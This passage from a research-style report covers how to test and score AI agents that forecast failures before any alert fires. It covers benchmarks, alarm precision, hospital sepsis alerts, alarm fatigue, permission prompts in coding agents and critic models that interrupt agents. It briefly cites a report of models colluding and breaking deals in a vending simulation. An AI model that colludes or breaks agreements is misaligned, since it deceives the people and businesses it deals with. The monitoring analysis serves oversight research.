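| Answered without monitoring or before finishing the diagnosis | 26% |
| Collected the right figures but misread them or did not analyse them | 26% |
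| Watched, but checked too rarely | 11% |

Agents that looked only once were occasionally right by luck when the program was healthy. A test with mostly healthy systems would therefore make a careless agent look competent. Agents also mistook ordinary variation in healthy programs for faults.

The models in this test are from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The instructions also list the possible types of fault, so the agent knows to look for one. The original scoring ignores timing, but *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reran the 34 tasks in real time and measured how soon agents answered. Agents that could take in new log entries while reasoning were about as accurate as ordinary agents and significantly faster.

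In larger simulations of computer operations, the agent usually starts from an alert. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put an agent in charge of live online services and introduced about 60 overlapping faults in an hour. Every two minutes, the agent received the list of alerts so far. It earned points for grouping the alerts correctly, finding the cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents rarely finished a repair while the fault was still active. *SREGym* (2026) gives the agent an explicit incident to resolve. Leading agents diagnosed up to 72.6% of its faults and fixed up to 78.5%.

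*SREGym* recommends live systems because a fixed snapshot reduces the job to sorting through logs, and the agent never sees how the system responds over time. That is also a good reason to use live systems to test for early warnings. But Tian and colleagues give an agent credit for a fault only if its report includes an alert that the fault set off, so a warning sent before the first alert would earn no credit.

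Ordinary software can forecast problems without a language model. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026) describes an agent that looks after Elasticsearch, a search database. Every minute, ordinary software fits a straight line to recent disk usage and other readings to warn of trouble hours ahead. The language model separately looks for similarities to past incidents. Any test of a language-model agent should compare its forecasts with the straight line's, because an agent that predicts no better adds nothing to the forecast.

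### Businesses that lose money slowly

In long business simulations, small problems have time to add up. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and faces dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported results from a version in which three models competed. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

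Suppose a supplier charges $1.00 for a drink that the agent sells for $1.50, and raises the price by 1% a month. No single increase looks important, but after a year the profit on each drink has fallen by a quarter. An agent that notices this in March could end the year with the same balance as one that never notices but chooses better products. The balance depends on the whole business, so it doesn't show which agent noticed the problem. *AutoVend* (2026) argues more generally that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Most business simulations still rely on them, including those that *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) reviews.

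*AhaBench* (2026) adds measures of average profit over time and the largest fall from an earlier peak to its vending simulation. These show when an agent lost money, but not whether it expected to. At each decision, the agent sees the current state of the business and summaries of at most eight recent steps. Unless the summaries include old prices, it can't compare this month's costs with last spring's. The benchmarks of decaying code described earlier have a similar limitation, because they score the code and not any warning the agent gives about it.

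A tester could easily adapt these simulations by having the agent write the business's owner a short monthly report that names anything likely to cause a loss in the next three months. The simulation would then continue, and the tester could compare the reports with what happened.

### A test with paired histories

A better test would give the agent pairs of histories that end in the same state, one harmless and one leading to failure. The simplest pair is the one suggested earlier for probes, in which one disk has stayed at 62% full and another has risen to 62%. This tests whether the agent looks at old readings at all, but an agent could pass by extending a straight line through them.

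In a harder pair, like those suggested for training, even the old readings are the same.

| | Database A | Database B |
|---|---|---|
| Disk usage 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 days ago | 46, 50, 54, 58, 62% | 46, 50, 54, 58, 62% |
| Last monthly purge of old logs | 20 days ago | 20 days ago |
| Log entry from 12 days ago | "Purge moved from 02:00 to 03:00" | "Purge off, auditors need the logs" |
| What happens on day 10 | Purge cuts usage from 70% to 46% | Usage passes 70% and keeps rising |
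| What happens later | Usage stays within its normal range | Writes fail on day 41 |
| Right response | Silence | A warning by day 11 |

The agent has the same job on both databases, such as rebuilding an index, and succeeds at it on both. It can message an engineer, but nobody mentions storage. The history it sees ends 41 days before the failure, so it can't pass the test by spotting damage that has already begun. The company needs the old logs, so switching the purge back on isn't an option, and new storage still takes 30 days.

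A rule based on the current level stays silent about both databases. A straight line extended by 60 days gives a warning about both. Each rule is right about one of the two, and would score 50% if the tester counted databases separately. The tester should therefore count a pair as correct only if the agent warns about B and stays silent about A. Both rules then score zero. An agent that warns at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability

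$$p(1-p)$$

which is never more than 25%.

The wording of the log entries must not reveal the answer. If the word "off" appeared only in dangerous histories, an agent could learn to react to the word, so some harmless histories should mention that something else is off. Pasternak and colleagues had GPT-5 look for such giveaways in samples of their cases, and generated the final set only when GPT-5 could no longer use them to solve any sample. Missing data should matter in some pairs too. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), the main sign before certain graphics processors dropped out was that their readings disappeared.

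Running every pair a second time with a direct question would show where an agent goes wrong. If it correctly answers "Will this database run out of space within 60 days?" but says nothing when nobody asks, it can make the forecast but either doesn't think to make it or doesn't think to report it. If it also gets the direct question wrong, better reporting habits won't help.

Half of the histories in such pairs end in failure, so the tester also needs to run the agent on a sample with a realistic base rate to learn how often its warnings would be right in practice. If an agent warns about 90% of the dangerous histories and 10% of the harmless ones, nine out of ten of its warnings on the pairs are right. If only 2% of databases are heading for failure, the same rates would make about one warning in six right. The true share may be higher, because the harmless histories in the pairs are deliberately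 hard to tell from the dangerous ones, and most healthy databases are easier to recognize.

The test should also run for many simulated days, because false alarms add up. An agent with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm has a 45% chance of at least one over 60 days, if the days are independent. The tester should count false alarms per database over the whole period, not per check.

### Scoring lead time and false alarms together

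An agent can always warn earlier by warning more often, so the tester has to hold the false-alarm rate constant when comparing lead times, as *PrefixGuard* does. For the database, the tester could report the share of failures that the agent catches at least 30, 20, 10 and 0 days ahead. An agent that catches 80% of failures five days ahead but only 20% of them 30 days ahead is little use to someone who has to order storage.

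Tests should also limit how early a warning can count. An agent that warns about a disk in January deserves no credit if the disk fills in December for another reason. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* counts a warning only if it comes in the 48 time windows before the event. For the database, the tester could accept warnings between 60 and 30 days before the failure.

For conversations in which a model's accuracy declines, Şenol counts a signal as an early warning only if it comes before an alarm based on accuracy itself, keeps false alarms within the set limit, and does both for more than one model. By the same standard, an agent monitoring a server must speak up before the ordinary alerts go off, because after that it is only repeating what the engineers already know.

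### How close existing tests come

The table compares some of these benchmarks with the proposed test. It also includes Tea Leaves, which tests forecasts of how language model training will go.

| Benchmark | Nobody names the problem | Evidence is a trend | Harmless cases included | Failure lies ahead | Timing scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| HALO-Arena | Yes | No | Yes | In risk scenarios | Yes |
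| KnowU-Bench | Yes | No, a habit | Yes | No | No |
| SentinelBench | No | In some tasks | Yes | No | Yes |
| DevOps-Gym | Types of fault listed | Often | Yes | Often | Only in the rerun |
| Tea Leaves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forecasts scored at eight later points |

Two safety benchmarks also have useful features. *AURA-Eval* (2026) pairs scenarios in which the agent can safely do what the user asks with scenarios in which it can't. It also stops runs early, either when the risk first appears or just before the agent acts on it. However, the danger in *AURA-Eval* comes from what the agent is about to do, not from a trend in its surroundings. *PASTABench* (2026) marks the best period for stepping in and scores monitors on when they interrupt an agent.

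*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the closest match to the paired histories. It collected 682 real training runs. Each run produces a curve, such as the model's error over time, and a forecaster usually sees the first 20% of the curve along with the run's settings and code. Some of the runs later failed, and no method could reliably tell them apart from healthy runs in advance.

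Models did far better when a written description contained the missing information. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained runs that differed by a code change that took effect only after the visible part of the curve. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the time was right in 46% of pairs.

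The two databases pose the same kind of problem, since their readings match and only a log entry shows that their futures will differ. The result suggests that leading models could tell the databases apart if someone gave them the entry and asked. In the proposed test, the agent would have to find the entry among thousands of others while doing a different job, and realise that an engineer needs to know about it.

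## What false alarms and missed warnings cost in practice

When failures are rare, most alarms can be wrong even if the detector is good. Suppose an agent checks 100,000 databases, and 1 in 1,000 is heading for failure. The agent catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of harmless cases that the agent flags, then

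$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Better recall barely improves precision. Even an agent that caught every failure would have a precision of only 2%. For half of its alarms to be right, the agent would have to cut its false-alarm rate, f, from 5% to 0.09%.

These alarms can still save more than they cost. At the costs given earlier, an alarm is worthwhile when the risk of failure is above 1.25%, and here the risk is 1.8%. The engineers spend about $2,800 on reviews for each failing database they find, and finding one saves $4,000 on average.

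But that saving depends on engineers preventing 80% of the failures they are warned about, no matter how many false alarms they have already seen. There is a 41% chance that the first 50 alarms are all false. If the engineers then start to skim, their reviews might take as long as before but prevent only half of failures. Each correct alarm would then save $2,500, and the alarms would lose money overall. The threshold formula treats the response as fixed, so an operator also needs to know how people respond when most alarms are false, which hospitals have studied for years.

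### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals run software that monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis and raises alerts. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records company Epic. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent check of the first version. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found 0.65.

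The first version also relied partly on what doctors already suspected. An alert adds little after a doctor has ordered a blood culture. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 53% of the time when it had just the data from before the order.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. About 3% of the visits involved sepsis. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis patients at some point before onset. The table shows the range across the four systems.

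| What counts as a right alarm | Recall | Precision | Alarms per right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm for a patient, sepsis later in the stay | 60% | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Any score above the threshold, sepsis within 12 hours | 22–42% | 3–5% | 21–35 |
| Any score above the threshold, sepsis within 4 hours | 25–44% | 2–4% | 24–69 |

The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If a patient crosses the threshold on Monday and develops sepsis on Wednesday, this counts as one correct alarm in the first row but as a long series of false alarms in the other rows. The first row is relevant to a nurse who adds patients to a watch list, and the others matter more to a doctor who has to come to the bedside for each alarm. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but precision stayed low.

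The 60% recall is also too high. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and it left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers recall there to about 42%.

The second version was better than the first at all four systems, and it still performed fairly well on data from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better.

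The best-known evidence on that question comes from TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins. In 2022 Adams and co-workers reported on 590,736 patients whom TREWS monitored at five hospitals. They analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality in this group was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not.

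All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals that use TREWS with hospitals that don't. Nobody assigned the response times at random. Doctors may respond faster on a quiet ward or when symptoms are obvious, and patients may survive more often in those cases anyway. Statistical adjustment can only correct for differences that appear in the records.

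Randomized trials avoid this problem, but they have been small. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two. In one emergency department, 285 sepsis patients had an alert that also notified a pharmacist, and 313 had standard care. The alert cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3 and raised the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks from 22.5 to 24.1. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

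*Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service. Mortality fell after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening, but it had already been falling in some of them. After the researchers allowed for earlier trends, the drop remained significant in two of three groups. There is fairly good evidence that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment, and weaker evidence that they save lives.

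### Alarm fatigue

Staff responses to sepsis alerts vary widely. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The 2026 commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. TREWS alerts were right more often, partly because the system issued them only after a sign of organ trouble, which probably reduced lead time somewhat. But clinicians also helped to design TREWS, so precision may not explain the whole difference in response.

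People who face many repeated or simultaneous alarms can become less responsive, which is known as alarm fatigue. Intensive care is the extreme case. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites studies that found an average of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is that people get too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest. The other is that they get used to an alert, so it works less well the longer it has been in use. The study covered 112 primary-care clinicians and more than 1.2 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine.

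The results favoured overload as the explanation for ignored reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Seeing more patients made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. An earlier study did find such a decline for alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial.

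If the 30% figure were causal and held at every level, extra reminders would eventually reduce the total number accepted. With n reminders per visit, that total is proportional to

$$n \times 0.7^{\,n}$$

which is 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.84 for five. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit, so a fourth or fifth reminder might have cost more acceptances than it gained. But the study compared different clinicians and did not change anyone's reminders. Those who received more may have received less relevant ones. Ignoring a reminder can also be the right decision.

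In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) tested 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward. The patient monitor produced 18 alarms at its default settings and 11 at settings adjusted to the patient. Participants dealt with 69% of the alarms at the default settings and 87% at the adjusted ones, where they also made fewer errors.

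This evidence for sending fewer alarms looks strong but isn't conclusive, because the study doesn't report how many of the important alarms participants missed. The adjustment removed seven alarms that required no action and kept all eight that did. Participants dealt with about 12 alarms in the first case and 9 or 10 in the second, so they could have handled all eight important ones both times.

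The finding about repeated warnings is probably the most useful one for the database agent. If the agent has already warned an engineer about a disk, it should add new information to that warning instead of sending it again.

### The cry-wolf effect outside hospitals

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings with no tornado). A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, with other measured factors held constant. The effect was about as large as that of warning lead time, so they concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more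 false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Surveys have given conflicting answers about whether people's behaviour explains this. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people soon after a tornado warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But most people thought false alarms were rare, even though more than half the warnings in most areas were false. A county's actual false alarm ratio also did not predict what its residents believed it to be. It's hard to see how false alarms could have made people complacent if they hadn't noticed them, unless the effect works through something vaguer, such as trust. Some other difference between the counties might also explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant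 caution.

In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found that actual false-alarm ratios did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act.

Repeated warnings can also lose their effect without being false. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) used records from 580,000 phones to measure how people responded to evacuation messages during the 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile. The first messages led people to leave at once, and later ones had less and less effect. The people most willing to leave had probably already gone, so this is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

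The doubts about tornado warnings shouldn't reassure anyone designing alarms for engineers. A household gets few tornado warnings, and ignoring one could be fatal. An engineer may get several alarms a day about problems that mostly fix themselves, which is closer to a nurse's situation.

### When survival looks like proof of safety

People can also learn to ignore correct warnings. The standard example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had assumed hot gas would never reach them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one of the rings. Tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, so the engineers judged the damage acceptable. More flights came back with damaged rings, some worse, and each safe return seemed to confirm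 the judgement. In January 1986, on the 25th flight, a joint failed on an unusually cold morning and all seven people on board died.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, while what counted as acceptable had expanded in small steps. The standard shifted with the damage, like the moving baseline described earlier.

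Twenty-four safe shuttle flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a 5% chance of losing the shuttle, 24 safe flights in a row would still have had a 29% chance of happening. By the formula used earlier to certify a monitor, 24 successes rule out with 95% confidence only a risk above about 12% per flight.

On the night before the Challenger launch, the discussion of temperature centred on flights with damaged O-rings, which had happened in both warm and cold weather. The commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights and found that O-rings had been damaged on all four of the coldest launches, but on only three of about twenty warmer ones. A tester who studies only the servers that crashed makes a mistake similar to looking only at the damaged flights.

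The same thing could happen with the filling disk. Suppose usage has climbed past 70% five times, and the purge has brought it back down each time. Engineers may conclude that 70% is safe, and an agent trained on their reactions would learn to stay silent. But five recoveries out of five don't rule out a 45% chance of failure next time.

Normalization of deviance is hard for the people involved to tell apart from sensible treatment of false alarms. In both cases, they discount a signal because nothing bad followed it. If 98% of alarms are false, ignoring an alarm turns out fine 98% of the time, whether or not it was a good decision. To judge the decision, somebody has to estimate how close the event came to causing harm.

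### Scoring events that did no harm

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has for decades estimated how likely events at nuclear plants were to lead to core damage. It set up its precursor program after a review committee called for more use of operating records in 1978 and a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Analysts start with a risk model of the plant, which lists the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core. They change the model to match what happened, for example by marking a broken pump as unavailable, and recalculate the chance of core damage.

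Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two emergency generators, each with a 5% chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that the operators can't restore power before the core is damaged. The conditional probability of core damage, given the storm, is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.00025$$

If one of the generators was already out for maintenance, the probability is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, which is 20 times higher than if none were out. In either case, a generator will probably start and nothing bad will happen. An operator who looked only at the outcome would treat the two events as equally harmless.

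Analysts also score faults that had no effect, such as a generator that was broken for a month while the grid stayed up. If the chance of losing the grid in that month was 0.2%, the fault raised the probability of core damage by 0.002 × (0.005 − 0.00025), or about 1 in 100,000. The program counts a fault as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million to that probability, and as a significant precursor if it adds at least 1 in 1,000. For events such as a reactor shutdown, the precursor threshold can be higher.

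The last significant precursor on the program's list dates from 2002 and involved the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The analysis combined cracked nozzles and damage to the reactor vessel's lid with possible faults in the emergency cooling system. The event scored 6 in 1,000, although the core was never damaged.

Analysts look for faults that overlapped in time. For example, if a generator fails its monthly test, it may have been broken since the last test it passed. If the other generator was out for five days of maintenance during that month, the plant may have had no working generator on those days. Nobody would have known at the time, because each record looked routine by itself.

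The screening keeps the work manageable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 event reports from plants in 2024. The first screening eliminated 141 of them, and closer analysis of the other 24 found nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth that no plant had reported. Eight of the ten were equipment faults that had lasted between 92 days and a year.

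Counting precursors would be a poor way to track danger. The program found 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A company that counted its agent's near misses without scoring them would have the same problem.

The scores depend on the models, and most of the plant models leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks more roughly. No model can include an accident that nobody has imagined. Companies seldom have anything like these models for their software, but they could start with a few common precursors. The earlier example of the nightly purge already includes this kind of calculation, since the disk eventually filled in about 7% of the cases where the purge timed out. Logging "7%" next to each timeout would be more informative than logging "success" when the retry works.

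### Which errors people notice

The person who sets an alarm threshold usually hears about false alarms much sooner than about misses. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 databases and the figures from the start of this section apply each year. The engineers will deal with about 50 false alarms a year, and the agent will miss a failure about once in ten years.

Suppose the engineers complain and the operator raises the threshold. False alarms fall to 25 a year, and recall falls from 90% to 70%. The engineers notice the improvement within weeks. Misses rise from one to three every ten years, which nobody could detect in a year or two. At the costs given earlier, the change saves $1,250 a year in reviews and adds $800 a year in losses from failures, so it is a good decision. If a failure cost ten times as much, it would be a bad decision, but the first few years would probably look the same.

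Some misses are never recorded. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would not count as a case, or as a miss for either the doctors or the model.

Tornado forecasting is an exception, because the weather service looks for tornadoes it did not warn about and keeps statistics on both misses and false alarms, so the trade-off between them can be seen. According to Lim and colleagues, an increased emphasis on reducing false alarms has lowered the false-alarm ratio since 2012, but the share of tornadoes detected and the lead time have also fallen.

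### People who approve an agent's requests

Coding agents have created a new version of the same problem. Many ask for permission before they run a command, and users may have to answer dozens of requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue."

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

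The drop from 17% to 5% may exaggerate the effect of fatigue, since testers who approve everything without reading may also get through more requests. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where deleting a file would have had no consequences for them, and Anthropic was arguing for the classifier, which is part of its product. The reported results don't include how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, so they cover only one side of the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Still, with a refusal rate of only 13.6%, people who click through routine requests are clearly a weak safeguard.

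In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger. Still, people seem to read a plan more carefully than they read repeated requests to run commands, which suggests that an agent should send a warning about a disk problem expected next month as a separate message, not as another permission request.

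Users who tire of the requests can also turn them off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. If an agent sends its warnings through the same channel as its unnecessary questions, users who turn off the questions may never see the warnings.

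## What happens after the alarm

Even a correct alarm helps only if the response does more good than harm. The response may come from a person, a stronger model or software that interrupts the agent, and any of them can spoil work that was going well. A successful response also makes the alarm harder to check later, because it prevents the failure that would have shown the alarm was right.

### Interrupting an agent that would have succeeded

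In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software acts automatically on forecasts of failure. They trained a small language model, called a critic, to monitor an agent and estimate how likely it is to fail. On tasks absent from its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software intervened in one of two ways. "Rollback" undid the agent's last action and let it try again. "Append" let the action stand but added a message telling the agent to reconsider. Each method ran with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, making four versions. The benchmarks were HotPotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (varied tasks for an assistant with tools) and ALFWorld (household tasks). The table shows success rates.

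| Benchmark | Model | No critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
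| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version outperformed the plain agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and even the best version lowered MiniMax's GAIA score by 30 percentage points. The only clear gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld.

Much of the harm came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. Qwen correctly answered one question with "1974", but after three interventions it searched further and changed its answer to "2004". MiniMax often got stuck in a loop of interventions, and the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%. A more detailed message, written by the agent's own model, reduced the harm for Qwen but increased it for MiniMax.

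The critic was also less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, it used all three permitted interventions on 78, although Qwen alone got only 42 wrong. Interrupting Qwen equally often but at random gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic. A better forecaster would have done less damage, but even with perfect predictions of which runs would fail, rollback would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points, because most failing runs still failed after the intervention.

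### When an interruption is worthwhile

Let p be the failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of good runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

$$pr - (1-p)d$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

If an intervention is as likely to spoil a run that would have succeeded as to rescue one that would have failed, it helps only an agent that fails more than half the time.

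Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 pilot tasks with and without the critic to measure how often it rescues failing runs and how often it spoils good ones. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, the critic rescued 12% of failing runs and spoiled 56% of good ones, so it would help only if more than 0.56/0.68, or 82%, of runs failed without it. Qwen failed 89% of the time, so the expected gain was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the critic did help, but the four versions gained only 1.1 to 2.8 points.

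A pilot this small leaves a lot of uncertainty when successes are rare. The published percentages would fit 16 successes in 150 runs, nine of which the critic turned into failures. In that case, d could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%, which would put the threshold anywhere from 71% to 87% even if r were known exactly.

Some runs also change from success to failure by chance. Qwen succeeds on 57% of HotPotQA questions, but at least one of two attempts succeeds on 68%, so about one success in five would become a failure on a second attempt, even without a critic. Roughly as many runs change from failure to success by chance, so the net change is still meaningful. However, a pilot needs a second set of runs without the critic to measure how much of r and d is due to chance.

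The rates also don't transfer well between tasks. Qwen's pooled figures for HotPotQA and GAIA were 17% for r and 22% for d, which gives a threshold of 56%. Qwen fails 81% of GAIA tasks, which is above that threshold, so an operator using the pooled figures would have switched the critic on. But every version of the critic made Qwen worse on GAIA.

If r is smaller than d, Vasudev and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish several attempts and choosing the best. With perfect choices, two attempts would raise success on HotPotQA by 6.7 to 11 points. This works when the agent can safely repeat the task, as it can when answering a question, but not when it is working on a production database.

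Often the best response to an error is to wait. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents fixed 725 of these themselves, in a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web. A predictor that saw at most five steps, ending with the error, caught 59–75% of the errors that the agents would not fix, depending on the model. The paper did not test whether intervening in those cases would have helped.

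### Warning a person instead

A person can usually investigate a warning without disturbing the agent's work. For example, an engineer can read the disk's history and check the purge settings without changing anything. d is then close to zero, so an alarm can be worthwhile at a far lower risk than the 82% in the ALFWorld pilot.

A false alarm can also lead people to make unnecessary changes. Suppose 1% of false alarms lead an engineer to break a working system, at a cost of $5,000 each time. This adds an average of $50 to the cost of a false alarm. By the formula given earlier, the minimum risk that justifies an alarm rises from 1.25% to about 2.5%.

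How much a person can fix after an alarm depends on when they take over. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an experiment at Alibaba with 647 customer-service workers, some of whom supervised an AI agent and took over difficult chats. When software escalated a chat because the problem was beyond the agent's abilities, service quality stayed close to that of chats handled entirely by people. When it escalated because the customer was already frustrated, ratings fell and more customers had to contact support again. Those escalations came later in the chat, and workers then replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions.

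Alibaba randomly assigned the workers but not the timing of escalations, so the late escalations may have involved harder customers. Still, a person warned late may prevent far fewer than 80% of failures.

### What a handover should contain

The recipient of a warning needs to know what is going to happen, why the agent thinks so, how long there is to act, what the options are, and how sure the agent is. Suppose that today is 1 March. The database agent could write:

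> Unless somebody acts, the orders database has about a 90% chance of running out of space in April, most likely between the 6th and the 17th. The disk is 62% full and has been filling by 0.8 percentage points a day since 9 February. The monthly purge normally stops this kind of growth, but according to a log entry from 17 February, it is off because the auditors need the logs. New storage takes 30 days, so the deadline for ordering it is 7 March. Moving the old logs elsewhere may also work, if the auditors agree.

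The deadline is based on growth at the fast end of the likely range, 0.9 points a day, because ordering too early does little harm. The log entry is the most important evidence, and an engineer can check it in a minute.

Published proposals already cover much of what an escalation should contain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on the original task word for word, the reason for escalating and the evidence for it, and next steps clearly labelled as suggestions. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) adds partial results and an account of what the agent was trying to do. Neither list includes a deadline, which matters more when the agent is forecasting a problem than when the problem already exists.

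*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent ask a question with fixed options, a time limit and a default action if nobody replies. If the default is to do nothing and nobody answers the warning about the disk, the disk fills up, so contacting a second engineer would be a better default.

The agent also can't assume that the recipient has understood. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at three commercial products that pass conversations from an AI agent to a person. The products transfer the history or a summary, but their documentation doesn't describe checking whether the person understood it. If the possible failure is serious, the agent could ask the engineer to reply with the action they have chosen and the date they will take it.

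### Experiments on handovers

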